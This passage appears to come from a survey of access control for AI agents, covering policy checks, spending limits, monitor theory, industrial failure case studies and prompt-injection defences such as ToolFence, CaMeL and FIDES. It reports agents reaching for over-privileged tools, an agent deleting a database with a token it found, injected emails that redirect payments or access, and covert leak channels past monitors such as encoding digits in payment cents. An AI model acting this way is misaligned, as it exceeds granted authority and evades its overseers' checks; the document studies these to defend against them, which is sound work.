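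In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) compared instructions with a more elaborate barrier, a prototype that checks both the agent's request and the data that comes back. For example, it can limit a query to the permitted records or remove a confidential field before the model receives the result. The authors work at the software company Redpanda Data, and the prototype is a simplified version of the company's product.

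Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that firms use to track work and support requests. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if the exact data appeared in its answer, or if the agent completed a forbidden change. Agents with six written rules about handling data failed in 57.6% of trials, while agents with the same rules plus the barrier failed in 0.2%. When the researchers gave each family of similar tasks equal weight, the estimated reduction was smaller, at 41 percentage points.

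The written rules mostly affected what the agents put in their answers. They cut the share of answers containing protected data from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules, and forbidden changes fell only from 8.1% to 5.5%. A second model that reviewed each message the agent wrote did little better, because by then the agent had already read the data or made the change.

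### When an agent picks a stronger tool than it needs

A policy check can't make an agent choose well among the tools it is allowed to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studies how often agents use a powerful tool when a more limited one would do. For example, an agent answering a question about a meeting could use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that opens the whole workspace, including email and files.

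Yang and colleagues wrote 544 scenarios, each with three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task by itself. During each test, calls to the lower-privilege tools returned temporary errors such as a lost connection. The agent had up to five turns, in which it could retry, switch to another lower-privilege tool or move to a stronger one. They counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before trying every weaker one.

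Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and under 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made it much more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The last 35 are debatable, because a person might also give up on the third weak tool after two failures. But the agent in the PocketOS case behaved similarly when it hit a credential problem and looked for another token.

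General safety training did not fix over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues compared two models trained to refuse harmful requests with the original versions. The training cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model also became much less harmful, but its over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

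Instructions to prefer weaker tools, and to retry at the same level before moving up, helped somewhat, but their effect faded once tools started to fail. Training aimed at this habit worked better. The model first learned from worked examples that compared the tools' privileges and treated temporary errors as temporary. It then practised in simulation, where it earned the most reward for finishing with a weaker tool and the largest penalty for using a stronger one without trying a weaker one first. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

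That still leaves more than a quarter of scenarios. If a task never needs the stronger tool, withholding it is more reliable than training. Training is more useful when the agent sometimes needs the tool, so the policy has to allow it.

### Who writes the policy

All of these checks enforce the policy as written, including its mistakes. Administrators are the obvious people to write it, since they know which suppliers the firm uses and which records are confidential. On ASB, handwritten rules reduced the attack rate to zero, compared with 3.9% for the model's rules. But administrators write their rules before the agent has a task, so the rules have to cover every task it might get. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them. Software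 can find rules that conflict or have no effect, but it can't determine whether a valid rule is the one the firm wanted.

Users may not want to settle permissions in advance, even when they know what they want from a particular task. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until an action came up. This group blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, while people who decided on every action as it came up blocked about 60%.

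A language model can write rules for each request in seconds, as it does in Progent, but some of those rules can look right and pass every syntax check while still being wrong. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that translated written policies into Rego, a language for access rules, in a single attempt. The model's version was wrong in 62.5% of cases where a policy was meant to deny something. Where access depended on who owned a record, the model left out the ownership condition 60% of the time. In one typical error, it turned a rule about "the assigned nurse" into a rule about anyone whose role is nurse.

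The Progent results look much better partly because they measure something else. A loose rule lowers the score on an attack benchmark only if one of the attacks exploits it. If a model wrote a rule that let the invoice agent pay anyone in the ledger, including former employees, the benchmark would not reveal this unless one of its attacks involved paying a former employee.

An administrator can set a policy's outer limits, and a model or developer can tighten them for each task. In the system by Millstone and colleagues, the owner of the data writes a policy, and a second policy for each agent can only restrict it further. The agent can't take any action that the owner's policy doesn't cover. Progent also has a fixed policy that overrides the model's rules, but the model's rules apply to any call the fixed policy doesn't cover. If an administrator forgets to forbid delete_record, the model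 therefore decides whether to allow it. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest also using a model as an assistant that asks the user about gaps in a request before writing the policy.

### The gap between a rule's wording and an action's effect

A rule checks only the text of a call, but the principal cares about its effects. The payment rule allows a second payment of the same invoice. It also allows a payment to a thief who has changed the account number stored under Oakley Timber's name, because the call pay("Oakley Timber", 4200) still satisfies the rule. Some systems also trace an argument's source, which can show that an account number came from a stranger's email.

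The gap is wider for general-purpose tools. With a command line, for example, an agent can delete files without using the command that a rule forbids. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system for agents that operate a web browser by mouse and keyboard. It checks the messages the browser sends to the website. Those messages show what the clicks do, such as posting a comment, but the system relies on the website's developers to explain what the messages mean.

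Millstone and colleagues handle this with a connector, a piece of software that translates each call into an operation on particular records and fields. Someone has to write a connector for every service, and the policy doesn't cover any operation the connector omits. Many tools come with little information to help the person writing it. In a survey they cite, only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular servers included a formal description of what they return.

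Even with a good connector, permitted calls can together produce a forbidden result. In one trial the barrier hid customers' email addresses, but the agent could still search by address and learn how many records matched. It searched for "@partner" and got two matches, then for "yara" and "singh" and got one each. In four other trials the barrier correctly removed the address, but the agent worked it out from the person's name and the firm's usual email format.

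Some of the rules that people write have no equivalent in a policy language. Developers often give coding agents a file of standing instructions, such as the CLAUDE.md file that Anthropic's Claude Code reads. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) reports that 84–96% of the security rules in such files had no matching enforced control (cited in Shah and Kathrotia, 2026, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*). The paper counts a control as matching only if the control is built in and covers the rule without blocking much else. Developers could enforce some of the unmatched rules with extra code, but the others depend entirely on the agent following its instructions.

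### The cost of refusing legitimate work

Stricter rules also block things the principal wants done. In the trials by Millstone and colleagues, agents with written rules did what the user had asked in 79.1% of cases, and adding the barrier lowered this to 60.9%. Much of the lost work was supposed to be stopped under the policy. The share of trials in which the agent completed permitted work without exposing anything rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. But only 5 of the 71 tasks needed no intervention from the barrier, which is too few to show how often it would interfere with ordinary work.

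Uppala also gave the three models 140 legitimate requests. When the proxy replaced written instructions, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% to 82.1%, and Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy didn't refuse any authorised call, so the changes must come from how the models behave with a different set of tools, and a shorter list apparently helps some models and hurts others.

After a tool call is blocked, a clear error message can let the agent finish the rest of its task. In the Slack example, the agent still posts the summary after Progent blocks the malicious email. But the message can also encourage a workaround. Progent's default text ends, "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". Suppose Oakley Timber sends a genuine invoice for $6,200. The payment rule blocks the full payment, and the agent follows the message and pays $3,100 twice. Each payment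 satisfies the rule, so preventing this requires a limit on the total.

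## Limiting totals, rates and sequences of actions

A cap of $5,000 per payment still allows the invoice agent to move $1 million by making 200 payments of $5,000 to listed suppliers. To prevent this, the monitor has to record the agent's actions and use that record in each new decision.

### Budgets and the token bucket

The simplest such record is a running total. The monitor adds up the agent's payments and refuses any that would take the total above a budget. A fixed budget suits a one-off job, but an agent that pays invoices every week would eventually use it up. The firm could instead allow $10,000 a week and reset the total every Monday. The agent could then spend $10,000 just before the total resets and another $10,000 a few minutes later.

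A token bucket avoids this sudden reset. Network engineers use it to limit how fast a computer sends data, and it can limit spending in the same way. The allowance starts at its maximum of *b* dollars and refills at a steady rate *r*. The monitor refuses any payment larger than the remaining allowance and subtracts each payment it approves.

In any period of length *T*, the bucket starts with at most *b* and gains at most *rT*. Since it can never go below zero,

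spending in any period of length *T* ≤ *b* + *rT*.

With *b* = $10,000 and *r* = $2,000 a day, the agent can spend at most 10,000 + 2,000 × 5 = $20,000 in any five days. If it tries to make the 200 payments as fast as it can, two go through at once, a third after two and a half days and a fourth after five days, for a total of $20,000. The last payment would go out on day 495.

The firm can also use the formula to choose the bucket's size and refill rate. If the finance manager reviews the payments once a week and stops the agent when something is wrong, a fault can cost at most $24,000 between reviews. If nobody reviews them, the agent can spend up to $740,000 in a year. A smaller bucket or a slower refill would lower these amounts, but the bucket has to hold enough for the largest legitimate payment and refill at least as fast as the firm's bills come in.

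A limit on total spending also misses smaller errors. A full bucket would let the agent split Oakley Timber's $6,200 invoice into two payments of $3,100, or pay the same $4,200 invoice twice. To catch these errors, the monitor needs a total for each invoice, but pay(recipient, amount) doesn't identify the invoice. The firm would have to add an invoice number to the call and check it against its own records, because otherwise the agent could make up a new number for each payment.

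The monitor should reduce the allowance when it lets a payment through, and restore it if the bank later reports that the payment failed. If it waited for the bank's confirmation before reducing the allowance, the agent could send ten payments of $5,000 before the first confirmation arrived. All the agents that draw on an account also need to share one limit. Two agents with a full allowance each can spend twice the limit, so a principal that uses several sub-agents has to divide one budget among them.

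### Permissions that expire

A permission can also end at a set time. Microsoft recommends in its security guidance for AI agents that an agent keep a stable identity with few permissions and get stronger ones only for the duration of a workflow. The time limit applies to the role, token or approval that grants the extra access. Microsoft warns that temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. In one of its examples, a team gives an agent a broad role for reading data and later wants it to fix the problems it finds. The team grants more access than it intended and never revisits the decision.

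Expiry is most useful against forgotten permissions. If PocketOS's Railway token had expired at the end of each domain job, the agent that deleted the database probably could not have used it.

But expiry does little to limit damage that happens as quickly as that deletion. If the invoice agent's permission to pay lasts only one hour and it makes a $5,000 payment every second, it can move $18 million. Expiry works better with a token bucket. If the permission lasts *E* days and nobody renews it, the agent can spend at most *b* + *rE* in total. Automatic renewal would remove that bound.

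### Rules about the order of actions

Some harms depend more on the order of actions than on their number. Suppose the firm gives the invoice agent a tool for sending email. Reading the ledger and emailing a supplier are each harmless on their own, but an agent that has read the ledger can then email the firm's accounts to a stranger.

A common remedy is to forbid external messages once the agent has read private data. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, uses a rule of this kind, "No Send after FileRead", to introduce the security automaton. This is a simple machine that keeps track of the current state and lists which steps are allowed in each state. For the invoice agent it needs only two states:

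| Current state | Agent reads private data | Agent sends an external message | Agent does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has read nothing private | Allow, and change state | Allow | Allow |
| Has read private data | Allow | Stop | Allow |

The same method can require an earlier step. For example, the monitor could allow a payment only after read_ledger has returned a matching order.

The rule against sending is easy to enforce, but the invoice agent reads the inbox at the start of nearly every task, so it could almost never email a supplier to query a bill. The firm could allow a few fixed messages, such as "Please resend your invoice", although even the choice between two fixed messages can reveal some private information. The monitor also can't safely return to the first state while the private data remains in the agent's context or in any memory the agent can consult later.

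The monitor must also recognise every way of sending data. Schneider warns that a system may have many, "some obvious and others buried deep", and that the definition of Send has to include them all. An agent with a web browser can put private data into the address of a page it requests. It can also send data through the pay tool. If it pays a supplier $4,200.17 for a $4,200 invoice, it can use the 17 cents to send the supplier two digits of its choice.

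### What a monitor can enforce by stopping an agent

Schneider worked out a general limit on what monitors of this kind can do. The theorem concerns a monitor that watches a single run of a program, step by step, and can stop the program before a forbidden step. The monitor knows what has happened so far, but it has no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. Three conditions follow for any rule that such a monitor enforces:

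1. The rule must judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. If the rule forbids a partial run, it must also forbid every continuation of it. The program might end at that point, so the monitor can't wait to see whether a later step puts things right.
3. If the rule forbids a run, the violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, which roughly requires that nothing bad ever happens. Formally, let *G* be the set of acceptable runs, and let σ[..*i*] be the first *i* steps of a run σ. *G* is a safety property if every run σ outside *G* has some *i* for which no continuation of σ[..*i*] is in *G*. Every unacceptable run therefore reaches a point after which nothing can make it acceptable.

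Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a run and stop it can enforce only safety properties. A spending limit is a safety property because the run becomes unacceptable at the payment that exceeds the limit. Rules on the order of actions are also safety properties. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin et al., 2012) gives access rules based on past actions as an example of safety properties.

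"The agent eventually pays every valid invoice" is not a safety property. However long the agent delays, it could still pay later, so the run never definitely fails. Stopping the agent would only ensure that it never pays. Schneider gives a similar example in which a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the provider from doing anything else until it delivers the service, but the provider can still do nothing.

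Adding a deadline can turn a rule into a safety property that the monitor still can't enforce. "The agent pays every valid invoice by Friday" is a safety property because once Friday has passed with an invoice unpaid, no later step can repair the run. But the monitor can't enforce it, since stopping the agent doesn't stop the clock. The theorem limits these monitors to enforcing safety properties, but they can't enforce all of them. If the deadline is ten tool calls instead, the monitor can technically enforce it by stopping the agent before the eleventh, but the invoice still goes unpaid.

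Information leaks fall outside the class for a different reason. Suppose the agent reads the firm's bank balance and then emails a supplier, "We will pay on Thursday." If it would have sent the same email whatever the balance, the supplier learns nothing from it. If it writes "Thursday" only when the balance is below $5,000, a supplier who knows this habit learns that the firm is short of money. The monitor observes the same run in both cases, and can't distinguish them without information about what the agent would have written if the balance had been different.

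A monitor can still prevent many leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading. Schneider points out that such a rule also forbids runs that leak nothing. In the extreme case, a monitor that forbids every action satisfies any safety property but makes the agent useless.

The theorem also implies that if several of these monitors run together and each can stop the program, the system enforces all their rules at once. A firm can therefore write its payment cap, spending limit and ordering rule separately, and enforce them in different places. These rules need little memory. A token bucket has to store only the current allowance and the time of the last update, however many payments the agent has made.

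Some monitors, such as Progent, can return an error message instead of stopping the agent. Schneider finds that this doesn't let a monitor enforce any additional rules, so the monitor still can't guarantee that the agent finishes its work.

### Monitors that insert or hold back actions

A monitor can enforce more if it can change the sequence of actions. *More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can insert actions and suppress the program's actions without ending the run. It shows that these monitors can enforce everything Schneider's can, and more.

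Suppose the firm wants every payment to have a matching note in an audit log, and lets the agent write the note just before or just after paying. If the agent pays first, the run is unacceptable if it ends there, but becomes acceptable if the note follows. This breaks the second of Schneider's conditions. A monitor that can only stop the agent would have to forbid paying first, even though the firm allows it. A monitor with the extra powers can hold the payment back until the agent writes the note and then release both, or it can write the note itself.

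This works because the missing action is simple and the monitor can identify it. To guarantee that the agent pays every valid invoice, the monitor would have to do the agent's job by deciding which invoices are valid and paying them. Holding actions back can also cause problems in practice, because an agent usually waits for the result of one call before choosing the next. The monitor therefore has to tell the agent that the payment is pending. If the agent treats that as a failure, it may try to pay again.

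A monitor that can insert and suppress actions still can't compare the current run with other possible runs. It could prevent the leak about the bank balance by replacing every email with the same fixed text, sent at a fixed time, but this would again block harmless messages. Schneider's theorem doesn't cover methods that use more information, such as analysing a program's code before it runs or examining its possible future states.

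### MCAS and the missing limit on repeated movements

Two disasters in other automated systems show what can happen when a limit applies to each action but not to the total. The first involved the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicates that the wings are meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail.

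MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, according to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing redesigned MCAS to work at lower speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had tested a false activation in the simulator only with the smaller movement.

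MCAS could also act repeatedly, as the US aviation regulator explains in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020). Pilots could bring the nose back up with an electric trim switch, which also moves the stabilizer. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, however briefly they had used it, and if the sensor was still reporting a falsely high angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. Each movement was a fixed amount, regardless of the stabilizer's current position, so two movements of 2.5 degrees with only a slight correction between them could add up to nearly 5 degrees. After several movements, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

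On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, false sensor data activated MCAS more than 20 times, and the crash killed 189 people. False data also activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and that crash killed 157 people.

Boeing employees had discussed the danger of repeated MCAS activations. In June 2016 an engineer asked whether a test pilot's trouble with them was a safety issue. A colleague replied that it was not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", according to the House Transportation Committee. Boeing had assumed that pilots would fully correct each movement, which would make several activations no worse than one. It had already built MCAS with a stricter limit on the Air Force's KC-46 tanker, where it could move the stabilizer only once per activation.

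MCAS had a limit on how far it could move the stabilizer in each activation, but Boeing raised that limit without testing a false activation at the new maximum. Nothing limited how many times MCAS could activate or where the stabilizer could end up. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) requires new software that adds both limits. MCAS can now activate only once each time the sensors detect a high angle of attack, and it must leave the stabilizer where the pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone. The software also compares two sensors and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time.

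These changes have close equivalents for the invoice agent. One activation per event corresponds to one payment per invoice. The limit on the stabilizer's position corresponds to a minimum bank balance, which accounts for the rent and other people's payments as well as the agent's own spending. The second sensor corresponds to checking an emailed invoice against the ledger, which is needed because a limit of one payment per invoice doesn't stop the agent from paying a fake one. The firm should also be careful about what resets a limit, because an agent that gets a new budget whenever someone replies to it or starts a new conversation can spend far more than the stated maximum.

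### Knight Capital and the market access rule

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept filling orders that it had already filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives a detailed account.

Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. A feature of SMARS called Power Peg once counted the shares bought or sold for each customer's order and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counting function to an earlier part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

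In July 2012 Knight installed new code on its SMARS servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once turned Power Peg on. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg ran without a working count and kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this information to SMARS.

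In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock in 80 companies and owed about $3.15 billion of stock in 74 others, which it had sold without owning.

Checks on individual orders could not solve this problem, which was the number of orders. Knight limited how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but that limit would have let through any number of orders at normal prices. It also didn't apply to these 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened.

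Knight also had a limit on the total. Many of the unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could block new orders. Its main monitoring program showed positions only after the trades had happened, gave no automatic alerts, and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. If the roughly $6.65 billion of positions had built up at an even rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to respond.

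A US regulation already required automatic limits. The SEC had adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with its main parts from July 2011. Two of its requirements bear directly on this case:

- Controls must prevent orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, in total, for each customer and for the broker itself.
- Controls must prevent erroneous orders, including those that are too large or badly priced, whether individually or over a short period, and those that appear to be duplicates.

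The SEC found that Knight had violated both. It had no firm-wide capital limit that could automatically block orders, and no adequate check just before orders left SMARS for the market. Some of its trading groups had position limits, but these ignored orders that Knight had sent but not yet completed. A token bucket that waits for the bank's confirmation has the same weakness. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case the first enforcement action under the rule.

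The SEC also noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The invoice agent's monitor could make a similar check before each payment, comparing the total paid so far with the total of the invoices the firm has approved. This would need no estimate of normal spending, and it would stop duplicate payments that fit within a weekly budget.

Knight's staff had no written procedure for such an incident and tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, and the losses grew. An automatic limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the orders before anyone understood the cause.

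## Acting for others and passing authority to sub-agents

Many harmful actions stay within every limit on single payments and totals because the agent uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

### Hardy's compiler

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers:

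1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output.
2. Staff wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in another file in SYSX, so they gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.
3. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.
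4. A user learned the name of this file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence and let it write over the billing records.

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until staff added the licence. Hardy found no good check to add to the compiler. It couldn't refuse to write to SYSX, because some users might have a legitimate reason to put output there. If it refused to write to BILL instead, someone would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file.

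Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the user's authority for debugging output and its own licence for statistics, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two sources of authority.

Hardy preferred capabilities, the key-like references that both identify an object and permit its use. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user who can't write to BILL has no capability for writing to it, so couldn't pass one to the compiler. The compiler would hold a separate capability for the statistics file and use it only for statistics.

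### An invoice that names a new account

The invoice agent also serves two parties. The finance manager gives it the authority to spend, and suppliers tell it where to send the money. Suppose an email that looks like Oakley Timber's invoice asks for payment to a new account, which belongs to a thief. The thief can't move the firm's money, but if the agent copies the new account number into a payment, the bank receives a valid request from a customer entitled to make it. As with BILL, the deputy uses its authority on a target that an outsider chose.

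Prompt injection gives the outsider more influence than Tymshare's user had. The compiler treated the user's input only as a file name. A language model doesn't restrict outside text to one use, so an email can affect which tool the agent calls as well as the arguments. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) counted 524 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo where the attacker needed a tool that the user's task did not. In another 85, the attacker needed only the task's own tools with a different argument, such as another recipient, so a list of permitted tools can't stop them.

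Hardy's solution would replace pay(recipient, amount) with pay(approved_invoice). When the manager accepts a bill, the firm's accounting system would issue an approved_invoice that fixes the account and amount and works only once. An email could not create one. But the manager would have to approve every bill in advance, and in many tasks the agent discovers the details only as it works. Several defences handle such tasks by tracking where each value came from.

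### Setting the bounds before reading anything

In ToolFence, a language model turns the user's request into a list of capabilities before the agent reads any outside text. This model receives only the request and reviewed descriptions of the tools. Each capability names a tool, says how many times the agent may use it, and sets a rule for each argument:

- A **fixed** argument must equal a value in the request or in a trusted record.
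- A **derived** argument must appear in the output of a particular tool during the current session.
- A **free** argument is up to the agent.

Arguments that carry authority, such as a recipient, must be fixed or derived. For the weekly invoices, the recipient's account could be derived from read_ledger. An account number that appears only in an email would then fail the check, even if the tool and the amount are right.

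Ordinary code checks every call against this list and reserves one use of the capability before the call goes out. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved, so an agent whose transfer stalls at the bank can't simply send it again.

The first list of capabilities often omits one the task needs. A separate model that doesn't share the agent's context can then add it. In tests on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, agents under attack completed 44.3% of their tasks with such additions and 35.8% without them, while the attack success rate hardly changed. Removing the rules on arguments raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

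If the list is right, ToolFence guarantees that no call goes out with an authority-carrying value from the wrong source, but a value from the right source may still be false. In a test on stored action proposals, it allowed 5 of 285 unauthorised calls, all from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. A false account number that a thief had put in the firm's ledger would pass the check in the same way. An attacker can also mislead the model that adds capabilities by spreading instructions over several records, so that the harmful step looks necessary for the task.

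### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text out of planning. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". CaMeL uses two language models. The first writes a complete Python program from the user's request and never receives what the tools return. The second reads untrusted text, for example to extract an amount from an invoice, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and can check each tool call against a policy before making it.

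*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can follow only the paths in a program written from trusted input. An email may affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. If the program has no step that forwards mail, an invoice can't make the agent forward the inbox.

An attacker can still change the values that pass through those steps. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a homeowner ask a CaMeL agent to give the owner's daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. Injected text in the message replaced her ID with the attacker's, and the agent followed its original plan and gave the attacker access. CaMeL's policies can restrict where an argument comes from, but the owner had asked the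 agent to take the ID from a message, so a useful policy would have to distinguish the daughter's messages from everyone else's.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks while keeping task performance comparable. Later measurements showed a substantial drop in task performance. Li and colleagues ran both systems with the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ASB, AgentLAB (attacks that unfold over many steps) and MCPTox (malicious tool descriptions). Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack.

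| Test | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% / 66.3% | 0.0% / 43.1% | 0.0% / 64.3% |
| ASB | 40.2% / 71.5% | 10.4% / 45.3% | 4.2% / 67.2% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% / 62.4% | 35.2% / 40.1% | 29.4% / 61.1% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% / 67.2% | 12.3% / 44.4% | 6.1% / 65.4% |

CaMeL was also slow. In 200 AgentDojo runs, the average time rose from 6.3 seconds to 81.7 with CaMeL and 10.3 with ToolFence.

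Li and colleagues built ToolFence, so they had a stake in the comparison. But Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, found a similar loss on a different benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL makes tasks harder partly because the planning model has to write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any of it.

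### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes, but labels everything it handles. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain, an integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything that combines *x* and *y* is untrusted if either of them is, and its permitted readers are

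*R*(*x*, *y*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

If the manager and the accountant may read the ledger, and the manager and the lawyer may read a contract, only the manager may read a summary of both.

Everything the agent's model reads affects the label of every later call it makes. FIDES can then apply two rules before a call runs. The agent may take a consequential action only on the basis of trusted data, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it.

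Under the first rule, an ordinary agent could no longer pay anyone after reading one email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. If the task depends on the text's contents, a second model without tools can read the text and answer a question about it in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A policy may let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer, because it is too short to contain injected instructions. The answer can still be wrong if the text misleads the second model.

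FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which prevents confidential data from flowing directly to places that unauthorised people can read. It doesn't prevent those people from inferring confidential information from the agent's choices, such as inferring something about the firm's bank balance from the payment date the agent promises.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. No attack succeeded when FIDES enforced its policies, but 21 did when it only hid data in variables. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, an agent with no policies completed 84%, a basic agent with the same policies as FIDES completed 42%, and FIDES completed 50%. The 8% improvement that the paper reports is the difference between the last two. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, that difference doubled to 16 points. Many of the remaining failures were deliberate refusals,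 such as when a user asked the agent to read a bill and follow the instructions in it.

The perfect security score also depends on accurate labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A firm has no list of the fields its attackers will use, and a field it wrongly marks as trusted will pass every check.

### Giving a sub-agent less than its parent holds

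An agent often splits a task and passes parts of it to sub-agents. Each sub-agent should receive no more than its parent holds. If *D*(*p*) is the set of actions that the parent's credentials permit, and *D*(*c*) the set it passes to the child, the rule is

*D*(*c*) ⊆ *D*(*p*).

If every handover follows this rule, delegated permissions can only shrink along the chain. As Shah and Kathrotia point out, ordinary code can check this without calling a model.

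The parent could ask the service that issued its credential for a narrower one. Macaroons, which a group led by Google researchers introduced in 2014, let the parent do the narrowing itself. They rely on a keyed hash *H*(*key*, *text*), which produces a short code that nobody can feasibly work backwards from. Suppose the bank gives the invoice agent a macaroon for making payments:

1. The bank keeps a secret key *k* and issues a token with an identifier *id* and the signature *s*₀ = *H*(*k*, *id*).
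2. The agent wants a sub-agent to pay only Oakley Timber. It adds the condition *c*₁, "recipient is Oakley Timber", and replaces the signature with *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *c*₁).
3. The sub-agent can narrow the token again for a helper of its own. It adds *c*₂, "amount is at most $4,200", and computes *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, *c*₂).
4. When the helper presents the token, the bank recomputes the signatures from *k*. It accepts the payment only if the last signature matches and every condition holds.

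To remove *c*₁, the sub-agent would need *s*₀, but it received only *s*₁ and can't reverse the hash. Adding a looser condition doesn't help either, because the bank requires every condition to hold.

This protects only the narrowed copy, so the parent must keep the original token where the sub-agent can't read it. Anyone who steals a basic macaroon can use it until it expires. A parent that accepts a false invoice can also issue a valid token that permits only a payment to the fraudster.

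### Copies and shares of a budget

Budgets need more than the subset rule, because copies multiply at every level of delegation. If the invoice agent gives its full $10,000 budget to each of four sub-agents, and each of them passes it to four helpers, there are 21 agents with a combined $210,000, although none has more than its parent. In general, if each agent copies a budget *B* to *n* others, through *d* levels of delegation, the total is

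*B*(1 + *n* + *n*² + … + *nᵈ*).

With shares, the parent subtracts what it gives away. It keeps *b*₀ and hands out *b*₁ to *bₙ*, where

*b*₀ + *b*₁ + … + *bₙ* = *B*.

Each sub-agent divides its own share in the same way, so the total remains *B* however many levels there are. With a token bucket, the parent must divide both the starting allowance and the refill rate.

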